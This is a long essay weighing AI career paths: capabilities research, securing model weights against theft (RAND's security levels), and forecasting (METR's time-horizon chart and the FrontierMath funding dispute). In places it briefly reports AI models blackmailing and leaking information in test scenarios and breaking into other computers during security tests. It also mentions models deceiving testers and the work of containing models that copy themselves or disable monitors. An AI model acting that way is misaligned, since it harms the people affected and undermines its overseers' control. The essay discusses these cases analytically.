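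Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to choose problems that bigger models won't solve anyway. This is good advice, but a high correlation between scores on a safety test and general capabilities doesn't show that work on the test speeds up AI progress. Taller children tend to read better because they are older, but teaching a child to read doesn't affect height. A researcher who spends two years improving TruthfulQA scores may only achieve what the next model would have achieved without her. The work becomes harmful if her employer presents the next model's higher score as progress on safety.

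Those models are now old, and later studies make the results harder to summarise. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests meant to measure the same thing often rank models differently. One accuracy score from BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. That score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model.

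In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied tests for AI agents, which are models that take actions by themselves. In one test, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models they tried on the test's main measure. They also measured how often models recognise harmless records as harmless. This rate had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on a general knowledge test among the first nine models, but only 0.16 among 20 models. Ren's correlations for chat models come from only 26 models, so the less extreme correlations could also be unreliable.

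Some newer evidence suggests that more capable agents can be more dangerous. Wang and colleagues found that more knowledgeable models did better at customer-service tasks but blackmailed and leaked information more often in fictional scenarios. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes several other tests on which more capable models misbehaved more or were easier to attack, although it relies on results that the tests' creators reported.

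### One researcher among 6,000

Someone who accepts that capabilities work is harmful may still think her own share of the harm is negligible. Expert 8 reasons that because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, one more researcher adds 1/6,000 to the field's efforts. Expert 8 thinks the benefits are probably much larger, since the researcher will learn a lot and may one day lead an important new area of safety research.

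If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, an average researcher would speed the field up by about an hour and a half for every year she worked, which sounds negligible. This estimate may even be too high, because an extra researcher in a crowded field often adds less than the average one.

But researchers differ greatly in influence. Expert 9 says the best ones are single-handedly responsible for a lot of progress. Christiano's estimate of his own effect also suggests a wide range. If "a few tenths of a percent" means 0.3%, he sped the field up by 18 times as much as Expert 8's average author, though partly because the field was smaller then. Most of the 6,000 authors also didn't work at a frontier company, where one person's improvement can go straight into the most powerful models.

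The calculation also unfairly compares the harm done by an average researcher with the good done by a future leader. Someone talented enough to lead a new area of safety research is probably also much better than average at making AI more capable. A fair comparison would assume the same level of talent, whether average or exceptional, when estimating both the harm and the good.

Expert 8 says the argument that one person adds little doesn't apply to big funders or companies. It also applies less well to career advisers, because if 300 readers take capabilities jobs on the grounds that each adds only 1/6,000, together they add 5%. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions, but doesn't reject it completely. I would give it some weight when someone takes a junior job for a year or two to learn, and very little when someone takes a job leading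 a research team.

### Work done after the main training run

Some capabilities jobs seem safer than others. 80,000 Hours wrote in August 2024 that building larger models, with more data and computing power, probably speeds up AI progress the most. It thought work after a model's main training run, such as fine-tuning it or building applications with it, usually speeds up progress less, although good products attract investment.

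This advice now looks out of date for at least one kind of work. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, in January 2025. This kind of training rewards a model for solving maths problems or writing code that passes tests, not only for pleasing human raters. It takes place after the main training run, but it can make a model much better at difficult problems. A model that programs well can also help its developers build the next one.

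Companies rarely publish the details, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the progress in 2025 and 2026 came from reinforcement learning and how much from larger models or better data. Still, anyone whose job is to improve a frontier model's reasoning or programming through reinforcement learning should assume that she is doing capabilities work. The older advice probably still holds for someone who uses an existing model to build a tool for hospitals.

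### Could slower progress be more dangerous?

Some people also argue that slowing AI down can backfire. Suppose the world's supply of AI chips doubles every year, and researchers hold back an important new training method for three years. When somebody does use it, there will be eight times as many chips to run it on. AI might then improve as much in a few months as it otherwise would have in three years, and nobody would have had time to study the models in between. People call this build-up of unused computing power a hardware overhang.

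Money and attention can build up in the same way. Christiano would prefer the first transformative AI to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because companies that are already spending heavily have less room to increase their spending suddenly. He also thinks most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. If he is right, an extra month at that stage would be worth more than an extra month now.

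The argument works only if companies keep buying chips during the delay. If slower progress made them buy fewer, the build-up would be smaller. The argument is also weaker if people use the delay to agree on rules that prevent a later rush, as one of Christiano's critics suggests. The critic adds that better AI would help reckless people as well as safety researchers. Expert 3's problem takes many years of work whether or not there is an AGI to study, so an earlier start would help a lot.

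Christiano claims only that these effects cancel most of the benefit of going slower. If avoiding some capabilities work delayed AI by ten weeks and the overhang cancelled eight of them, the world would still gain two weeks. So the overhang is a reason not to give up a valuable safety project just because it speeds AI up a little, but it's a much weaker reason to take a job that does nothing but speed AI up.

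OpenAI has used a similar argument to defend developing and releasing AI quickly, on the grounds that society can then adapt gradually. 80,000 Hours thinks that Sam Altman, its chief executive, undermined this argument by pursuing large projects to increase the supply of computing power. By the same reasoning, someone who worries about an overhang should be especially reluctant to take a job designing faster AI chips.

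## Information security roles

The engineer's first offer is a job in information security, which many advisers treat as one of the safest choices in AI risk. Most of the debate is about stopping people from stealing AI models, but the field also includes stopping people from secretly altering them, stopping AI systems from misusing the computers they run on, and checking that companies and countries keep their promises about AI.

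### The case for protecting model weights

Training a frontier model is expensive, but running it is cheap. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Producing 750 words with such a model cost less than half a cent. A thief who copies the weights therefore avoids almost all of the cost, as well as the research and data collection. The thief still needs computers to run the model and some knowledge of its design, but may be able to work out the design from the weights.

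The thief also escapes the company's safeguards. In *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs the RAND centre that did this research, explains that a company can't monitor a copy running on somebody else's computers. The thief can also remove safeguards by training the model a little more. Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, describes how his research group did this to Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. (Meta had published the weights, so the group didn't need to steal them.)

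A stolen model may remain dangerous after the company has released a better one. Nevo accepts that an old model matters less in a competition between countries. But a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so a year later.

Ladish, who once worked on security at Anthropic, adds that whoever steals a model is unlikely to handle it carefully. Many plans for keeping advanced AI under control rely on the developer to work slowly and test a lot. A government that steals a model because it fears falling behind probably won't do either.

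Holden Karnofsky makes the broadest case for security in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a collection of interview extracts. He can think of almost no way for the future to go well if someone with bad intentions steals a powerful model. He calls security "quite robustly important" because the argument is the same whether one fears AI with the wrong goals, new weapons or something more exotic. He doesn't think security has to be perfect, because if a government needs several extra months to steal a model, the company may have a better one by then.

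In the same collection, Rob Wiblin suggests that better security should appeal to people who otherwise disagree about AI. It keeps dangerous technology from terrorists and rival countries, which pleases people who work on national security, and it lowers the risk of extinction. He guesses that almost everybody else would consider it neutral at worst. Tantum Collins, who has advised the White House on AI policy, agrees.

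80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is, because if a careless company has built a dangerous model, a theft gives the model a second careless owner without taking it away from the first. It doesn't take the same view of jobs in the company's communications department.

The case for these jobs is strong, but it has less independent support than the list of names suggests. RAND thanks Karnofsky, whose former foundation funds 80,000 Hours, for helping with its report. Some people outside this circle disagree. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, criticised policymakers for talking about weights as if they were munitions. Someone who wants companies to publish their models, so that anyone can study and change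 them, has little reason to want the weights secured.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The list includes familiar methods, such as guessing passwords and bribing staff, and methods that surprise even security professionals, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it is plugged into. The researchers then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it would probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

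| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A second check at login, records of who used what |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic or moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own staff | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of protection |
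| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored hackers in most of their ordinary operations | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority | People are still working this out |

Limiting how fast data can leave works because frontier models are huge. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a thief needs 23 days to copy it, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing.

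The reason for requiring staff to use the weights without copying them is that the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can read them. Nevo gives the example of a company where 50 people can read the weights and the chief executive is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If they act independently, the chance that nobody leaks the weights is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With five such people, it is about 90%. Nevo doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees she could trust that much, given what the weights are worth.

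In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. He thought they needed SL5 because they would be top-priority targets for the most capable governments. RAND had suggested that the necessary research might take up to five years, and Ladish guessed that reaching SL5 could cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind rivals that didn't.

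His guess is now more than two and a half years old. Security teams have grown, and Anthropic's had gone from two part-time staff in 2022 to a few dozen people by the time he spoke. But companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their defences, so outsiders can't easily tell what level they have reached. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the first version of a detailed standard for the top level, appeared only in 2026, which suggests companies were still some way from meeting it.

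### Could better security encourage a race?

*Hot Take*, an online post, argues that making AI companies more secure could make things worse. On this view, if anybody could steal any model, nobody could gain much by training one, so few people would pay for it. If theft were impossible, whoever built AGI first could dominate everybody else, which would create a huge incentive to race.

Suppose a country is deciding whether to race for a lead in AI. The lead is worth 100, racing costs an extra 30, and the lead becomes worthless if a rival steals the model. With an 80% chance of theft, the lead's expected value is only 20, which is less than the cost of racing. If better security lowers the chance of theft to 30%, the expected value rises to 70 and racing becomes worthwhile. Racing is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft is below 70%.

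In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly count possible theft among the reasons the winner of an AI race may not get a decisive advantage. In their revised scores, a country gets 3 points if neither side races and also 3 if it races while its rival holds back, so it gains nothing by racing alone. But they accept that AI developers might learn to prevent cyberattacks reliably. If that raised the score for racing alone from 3 to 4, a country would again gain by racing while its rival holds back.

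*Hot Take* notes, however, that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion to build AGI even though AI companies could not protect their models from governments. If the argument were right, investors should have refused to invest.

One likely explanation is that theft destroys only part of a lead's value. A foreign government that steals a model can't easily sell it to the company's customers, and copying takes time. If a lead is worth 100 without a theft and 50 after one, an 80% chance of theft gives it an expected value of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100, or 60. That is twice the cost of racing, and even certain theft would leave the lead worth 50. Better security would then make racing more attractive, but the company would race either way. Since companies are already racing hard, this version seems to fit them better. The original version may fit governments better, because they care more about whether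 a rival has the same weapon than about sales.

People who favour security can also reply that a leading company can slow down without falling behind if its model is safe from theft. Suppose a company is a year ahead of its nearest rival. If nobody can steal its model, it can spend nine months on safety tests and still be three months ahead. If a rival has already copied the model, the same tests could put the company nine months behind.

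But a company that is able to pause may not choose to. Suppose better security leads to a race that doubles the risk of disaster from 5% to 10%, and a pause by the winner would bring it back to 5%. Leaving aside any harm done by thieves, security makes no difference if every winner would pause. If only half would, the average risk is 7.5%, so security has made things worse. The effect of security therefore depends heavily on who is likely to win.

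Trying to discourage racing by leaving a model's weights badly protected until just before the model becomes dangerous probably wouldn't work. The highest levels of security take years to build, and investors who expected the protection to arrive would start racing before it did.

One engineer won't lower the risk of theft from 80% to 30%. Her effect on anyone's decision to race will be tiny, but her effect on theft will be small too, so the racing argument still matters. The possibility of racing is a real downside of security against foreign governments, but it rests on a guess about how those governments think, and the harm a thief could do with a dangerous model is easier to predict.

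### What secrecy costs

Security can also make it harder for outsiders to find out what a company is doing. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), racing is likely to promote secrecy, which hinders proper public debate about the risks. If better security encourages racing, it will therefore also add to secrecy indirectly.

How much secrecy an information security worker would create depends on what she is protecting. Model weights are a very large file that few people need to read in full, and a company can keep them secret while still publishing the model's safety test results. Ideas for making AI better are much harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that one person can pass on some of these ideas in a short conversation, or by letting someone see a screen.

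RAND researchers mainly recommend that companies protect their ideas by limiting what each person knows to what their own work requires. Keeping ideas from the most capable governments might require isolated buildings, intensive staff checks, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. The researchers call these major trade-offs and leave companies to decide which ideas deserve such protection.

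Security rules that limit whom staff can talk to could hide safety problems even from people inside the company. One team might know that a model deceived its testers, while another knows what the company changed in training that month. If the two teams can't talk to each other, nobody will connect these facts. Staff also couldn't ask an outside expert to settle a technical argument, so the most senior person would be more likely to win it.

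RAND's third level also includes a programme to watch for dangerous insiders, and its definition mentions disgruntled employees alongside criminals. Someone collecting evidence for a regulator may look very much like someone stealing the company's secrets, so whistleblowers need protection that a security team can't override.

Some secrecy about ideas is useful because it keeps advances from spreading to careless competitors. A company can let outside testers use a model without letting them copy it, which is the purpose of RAND's restricted software. The engineer could ask whether METR or the UK institute would keep its access under the new rules. If the company answers that security makes outside testing impossible, she has reason to be suspicious, because RAND's plan for protecting weights doesn't require excluding outside testers.

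### Who controls the protected model

Karnofsky wants people with good values to control the most powerful AI systems. Security helps achieve this only if the company or government that built the model already has good values. If its leaders want to seize power, a well-protected model will help them, because nobody else will have one as good.

80,000 Hours guesses that security work helps however responsible the company is, but this looks least likely to hold when a company might use its model to seize power. Securing a careless company's model may still be better than letting a second careless owner get it. But if a company plans a coup, its sole control of the model could be worse than several organisations having it, since they might be able to stop one another. Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving recommends security work in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, but lists concentration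 of power among the arguments against it.

Theft is a poor way to spread control of AI. Foreign intelligence agencies and large criminal groups are the most able to steal a frontier model, and neither is likely to defend voters against their own government. If the danger is that too few people control AI, openly giving some control to courts, legislators or several companies would be better.

Some kinds of security also restrict the people in charge. RAND's third level requires more than one person to approve sensitive uses of the weights. If this applies to the chief executive, he can't secretly copy the model for his own purposes. Checks for secret loyalties, which are hidden habits trained into a model so that it serves one person or group, also restrict leaders, because a founder might plant one as well as a foreign spy.

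The engineer should therefore ask who could overrule the security team. If the founders can bypass every control without leaving a record, her work will protect the founders but give no one else any protection against them.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how countries might deter one another from using AI to dominate the world. If one country's project came close to succeeding, a rival would sabotage it, perhaps first by hacking and later by attacking the data centre. Each country would know this and hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

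This works only if countries can damage one another's projects. Suppose a rival expects to lose 50 if a project succeeds, 10 if it hacks the project and 60 if it bombs the data centre. The rival will hack, and the country that runs the project will expect this. If perfect computer security rules out hacking, the rival would lose more by bombing than by letting the project succeed, so it does nothing and the project goes ahead. If the rival fears the project more and expects to lose 80 from its success, it will bomb the data centre instead.

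Better security might therefore remove the threat that held a reckless project back, or lead to a pre-emptive strike, an act of war, where there would otherwise have been a computer failure. Chaver also mentions a pre-emptive strike as a risk of better security.

A company can make its weights almost impossible to copy and still be vulnerable to sabotage, for example because it depends on one power line. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want companies to protect weights from terrorists and other rogue groups. At the highest security levels, preventing theft is harder to separate from preventing sabotage, because an isolated network and carefully checked equipment will keep out saboteurs as well as thieves.

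The theory also works only if rivals correctly judge how close a project is to success. If they know too little, they may attack a project that was never a threat. Extreme secrecy makes that mistake more likely, and an agreement to inspect each other's work makes it less likely. I give this objection less weight than the argument about racing, because it depends on a government noticing the danger in time, sabotaging the right project and avoiding a war.

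### False comfort

Wiblin put another objection to Karnofsky. If even a huge security effort only raised the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, a government could easily pay that, and everyone else might wrongly think the model was safe.

Karnofsky answered that hiring many excellent security people would make everyone feel less secure. Few people now know how hard the model is to protect, and that would change if the new hires all said it wasn't safe. He also disagreed that a billion-dollar theft would be easy. People often fail at difficult operations, and a few failed attempts might delay a theft long enough to matter. He added that a government might hesitate if it expected to be caught and punished.

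The point about difficulty is convincing, but the one about honest warnings assumes that security staff can speak freely and that the people who decide whether to train the next model will listen. An engineer may write an alarming report that only her managers read, while the company publicly praises its security team.

Partial security can do harm even when everybody understands its limits. Suppose a company has an 80% chance of having its current model stolen, and the theft would do 10 units of harm. The expected harm is 8 units. If the company cuts the chance to 40% and then feels able to train a model whose theft would do 30 units of harm, the expected harm rises to 12. Halving the chance of theft reduces expected harm only if stealing the new model would do less than twice as much harm as stealing the old one.

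Some companies have made this link official. RAND describes voluntary policies in which a company promises stronger security for riskier models. This is better than building dangerous models without protection, but if a company keeps its promise, the next model can go ahead only if the security team succeeds. A security engineer might then do more to advance capabilities than many of the researchers do, even though she never touches the training code.

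Before accepting a security job at an AI company, a candidate can partly check whether her work would let the company build its next model sooner. If the company would build the model on the same date whatever she achieved, her work would improve security without speeding up development. If the company would wait for her security work to be finished, she needs to decide whether she wants that wait to end.

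### Different jobs and different attackers

The objections about racing and sabotage mostly concern security against powerful governments. Criminals who steal a model won't stop a country from dominating the world, and peace doesn't depend on hackers for hire. Moving a company from SL2 to SL3 is close to robustly positive because it would stop many criminals and disloyal employees, while the most capable governments could still steal the weights with some effort. The main exceptions are that people who want the weights published would object, and that some companies would treat the improvement as permission to build a more dangerous model.

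SL5 is harder to judge. It would stop the thieves most able to use a stolen model on a large scale, but it would also do the most to make racing worthwhile and to hide a project from the world. I think it probably still lowers the risk, mainly because a government that steals a model in a panic would be a very bad owner. Someone who fears the company or its government more than foreign governments could reasonably disagree.

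Security jobs also differ in what they protect.

| Job | How it could help | How it could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting weights | Keeps dangerous models from thieves | Makes a lead more valuable and protects a bad owner |
| Detecting tampering | Finds hidden instructions or secret loyalties | Reassures people about a model with a loyalty that the checks missed |
| Containing AI systems | Stops a model from copying itself or disabling its monitors | Encourages a company to use a model that it can't trust |
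| Verifying agreements | Lets rivals check that neither is cheating | Hides cheating if the checks are weak |
| Offensive research | Finds weaknesses before an enemy does | Gives attackers a method that works |

RAND's five levels cover only the copying of weights, not tampering. A company could reach a high level and still train its model on data that an attacker had altered. Checking for tampering avoids most of the objections above, since it doesn't make a lead more valuable or require the company to hide its safety results. But it makes a model more trustworthy for whoever controls it, so it also helps a bad owner unless the checks cover changes the owner makes.

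The argument about racing is weakest against verification work. Two countries may both want to stop but keep going because neither can tell whether the other has stopped. Engineers are trying to solve this with chips that can prove their location, packaging that shows tampering, and cryptography that lets an inspector confirm what a data centre is doing. If the checks work, both countries can slow down. But if one learns to fool them, the other will slow down alone, so an unreliable system could be worse than openly admitting that nobody can check.

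Offensive research has the least predictable effects of these roles. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model, which the company said could find weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in the previous year. An attacker with the same model could have exploited those bugs. A researcher who finds a new way to break into AI systems faces the same choice on a smaller scale, and should normally tell the people who can fix the weakness before anyone else.

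Chaver thinks there is also less need for more of this research. She would prioritize protecting weights, verifying how people use computing power and containing AI systems that misbehave over attacking models or measuring their hacking skills, which already have more money and awareness. She estimates that about 120 people had contributed significantly to the neglected problems, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time workers. One more would add around 2%, compared with the 1/6,000 that Expert 8 calculated for capabilities research. Chaver calls her investigation relatively shallow, and her foundation funds this kind of work. But even if she has missed half the field, one person could make a noticeable difference, good or bad.

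### The 2026 review of AI security careers

80,000 Hours' 2026 career review *AI security* recommends the field mainly to people who already have security experience. They can learn what they need to know about AI on the job or on their own, while an AI researcher would need years to become good at security. The review reports the greatest shortages in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and advises experienced applicants to start applying at once because organisations need people so badly.

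The preference for experience also helps to avoid harm. RAND warns that at the lowest level of security, companies that build their own tools are more likely to introduce new weaknesses than to fix known ones. A beginner who designs a protection system for a frontier company could easily introduce weaknesses too, and they might go unnoticed until a thief finds them. 80,000 Hours advises beginners to become expert in one narrow area quickly, join a research fellowship or work at a leading research organisation. On any of these paths they would have someone to check their work, which they might not have at a small AI safety organisation where nobody else knows much about security.

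In its review, 80,000 Hours describes two main drawbacks of the career. AI changes so fast that a person's work may soon be out of date or never get used, and colleagues may know too little about security to give useful feedback. Both might make the work useless. The section on downsides doesn't mention racing, secrecy, concentration of power, sabotage as a deterrent, false comfort or any other way security work might backfire.

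Elsewhere in the review, 80,000 Hours concedes that AI which is both secure and well behaved could become the focus of an arms race, or help whoever controls it seize global power. It offers this as a reason to work on verification, not as a drawback of protecting weights. It also makes the opposite argument, that countries may keep racing because they can't secure and check their AI systems well enough to trust a treaty. Both effects are plausible, and both matter when choosing between jobs.

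The review also covers work on containing AI systems. The danger of AI systems escaping their limits became more concrete in 2026, when AI models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests. An engineer who builds better barriers against this doesn't help protect any country's lead in AI from spies. Her work may still make her employer more willing to use a model it doesn't trust, but if the employer would use the model anyway, the barriers are an improvement.

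## Forecasting and measuring AI progress

Forecasters and people who measure AI progress neither build AI systems nor guard them. They tell other people what AI can do now and what it may be able to do later, mostly in one of four forms:

- probability forecasts, such as a 30% chance that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's whole job by 2029
- measurements of trends, such as how quickly AI systems are becoming able to do longer tasks
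- benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI models
- scenarios, which are detailed stories about how the next few years might go

Governments, journalists, investors and the AI companies themselves use this work. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, says in *Support us* that its larger clients include the British government, the EU's AI Office, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia.

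Karnofsky's *Jobs that can help with the most important century* lists forecasting as a useful job. He reasons that people would make better decisions if they knew, for example, when AI will be powerful enough to defeat all of humanity. Forecasting doesn't make any model more capable, and a careful decision-maker should want good information whatever they think about AI, so the job looks robustly positive.

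Karnofsky is less sure that anyone can forecast AI progress well. Forecasting organisations usually find good forecasters by scoring them on many questions that soon have clear answers, such as who will win an election. Nobody can build a record like that on whether AI will defeat humanity. But people can practise on public forecasting sites in their spare time and find out whether they have any talent for forecasting before they give up another job.

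Forecasts of AI progress can do harm because careless people read them too. A chart that persuades a minister to speed up safety laws may also persuade an investor to fund another data centre.

### METR's chart and the investors

METR publishes the best-known measurement of AI progress. It hired expert programmers to do a set of software tasks, recorded how long they took, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR first found that time horizons were doubling roughly every seven months, and more recently every three to four.

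Some readers wrongly take a 12-hour horizon to mean that a model can work for 12 hours without making a mistake. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, describes METR's chart as showing how long AI systems can work before they go wrong, and uses it to predict the future of employment. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus describes a wave of alarm on social media after METR updated the chart in May 2026. He points out that the chart covers only software tasks and that models do much worse if they have to succeed 80% of the time.

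METR wanted to inform the public and policymakers, but the chart has also become an advertisement for AI. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time horizons, that Wall Street investors study the chart closely, and that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres hoping to keep the line rising. The article doesn't name anyone who would have spent less without the chart, and investors can also look at sales figures and the models themselves. Christiano and his critic estimated how much investment ChatGPT added, but nobody seems to have done the same for the chart.

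Some forecasters work directly for investors. Sequoia hired Epoch in 2025 to study how AI improves as companies do more reinforcement learning. The clearest case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He then started an investment fund with the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by summer 2025. His forecast helped move a lot of money towards companies that would gain from fast AI progress, although much of it bought existing shares, which doesn't give the companies new money to spend.

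### Could a story about a race start one?

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the most widely read scenario about AI. In it, China steals the best model of a leading American company, and the company rushes to stay ahead. In one ending, the company keeps racing and its AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, it slows down and humans keep control of AI, but a small group of them has enormous power.

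"AI 2027" presents its scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation, and invites readers to argue with it. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that it made a frightening outcome look unavoidable, and that this made the outcome more likely.

Huang's worry makes sense if each government's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose a government loses 20 by racing, while by holding back it loses 50 if its rival races and nothing otherwise. If it puts the chance that its rival will race at 30%, holding back has an expected loss of 15, so it holds back. If a vivid story raises its estimate to 50%, the expected loss rises to 25 and it races, even if the rival never planned to.

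But *AI 2027* also describes how a race could end in disaster. If the same story leads the government to believe that the loss from racing would be 40, it should still hold back. The scenario is therefore most dangerous when readers believe the part about China but doubt the part about AI killing everyone.

The US vice-president, JD Vance, may be one of them. He said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, and he worried that China might carry on if America paused. This shows that the scenario reached the top of the US government, but not that it changed anything there. Three months earlier, before it came out, Vance had already told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety wasn't how anyone would win in AI.

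### OpenAI and FrontierMath

A benchmark can speed up AI more directly, because it gives developers something to aim at. Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians contributed under signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch told them not to email the problems or use shared online editors. Most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

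In fact OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems. It owned them, and it could read the solutions as well as the questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains how this came out:

1. Epoch's contract required OpenAI's permission before it could publicly reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement.
2. OpenAI agreed shortly before it announced its o3 model on 20 December. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper, but didn't mention who owned the problems or who could see them.
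3. In January 2025 an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained about the secrecy, and Epoch disclosed the rest.

The contract didn't stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch had told some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised under the post and said that Epoch should have refused to sign without the right to tell them everything.

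He added that OpenAI had promised, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. One of the mathematicians replied that even a written promise wouldn't reassure him much, since nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Epoch's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's claim that o3 had scored about 25%, but he couldn't vouch for it because Epoch was still preparing the 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't see.

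OpenAI could benefit from owning the problems without training on any of them. Its researchers could train a small model in 20 different ways, test every version right away, and keep the best one. If only Epoch could run the test, they would get one score when the finished model came out, which wouldn't show them how to improve it. Several people who commented on the post thought this was the real harm, and that some mathematicians had contributed because they wanted to warn the world about dangerous AI.

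Another commenter explained the objection to others but still thought FrontierMath did more good than harm. He expected the benefit of informing the world to outweigh the harm of speeding up AI a little, and he cared more about how suddenly powerful AI arrives than about when. His critic replied that the information would do little good if Epoch avoided talking about the risks. Epoch describes itself as neutral on whether AI progress is good, and accepts that many of its projects may advance AI.

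OpenAI denied using the problems to guide the development of o3, and nobody has shown that it did. The secrecy and special access are well documented. Any effect on the speed of AI progress is still a guess, but the fear is reasonable when the company that funds a test also has the answers.

Epoch has since become much more open. It promised to tell contributors about funding and access before they start work, and it publishes a list of its larger donors and clients. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now states that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes a newer set of unsolved problems, for which Epoch sells access to the programs that check solutions and commits to offering everyone the same terms. This removes one company's advantage, but every company that pays still gets a target for improving its models.

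Forecasters may also take their skills to companies that speed up AI. In 2025, Besiroglu and two other former Epoch researchers founded Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI and aims to automate all work. An advertisement in Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* listed a base salary of $300,000 to $400,000 for software engineers at Mechanize.

### How often forecasters are wrong

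A wrong forecast can do harm even if it attracts no investment. Suppose a government needs three years to pass a safety law and set up an agency to enforce it. If forecasters expect dangerous AI in 2035, the government may start in 2032, which is too late if it arrives in 2030. If forecasters instead expect it in 2028 and it doesn't arrive by then, ministers may ignore the next warning.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly good arguments that the best models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5's was about three hours. A year later he was too cautious, expecting AI to speed up AI research by 15% to 30% in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated in November that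 progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace, mostly because of AI.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest time horizon of any AI model would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra already considered her forecast much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is also substantially underestimating progress.

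Kokotajlo and his colleagues instead overestimated the pace of progress, at least at first. When they graded their predictions for 2025, the quantities they had forecast were moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*, though most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. By November 2026, Kokotajlo thought AI would start rapidly improving itself in 2027 "after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

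People disagree about how well *AI 2027* matches current progress. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings at Anthropic put the world several months ahead of the scenario. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the scenario with data from inside OpenAI and Google about real research work, and calculates that it overstates the length of task AI can complete 80% of the time by a factor of more than 100. METR measured progress on well-specified tests, while Naam looked at messier everyday work. A policymaker who hears only one of these assessments will get a very misleading picture.

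The measurements are also uncertain. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the model that surprised Cotra, had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that range covers more than 14 months of progress. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, thinks this score did a lot to convince people that AI progress was accelerating, and that the apparent acceleration might have been an artifact of the test. Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. When Epoch updated FrontierMath in June 2026, it changed 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

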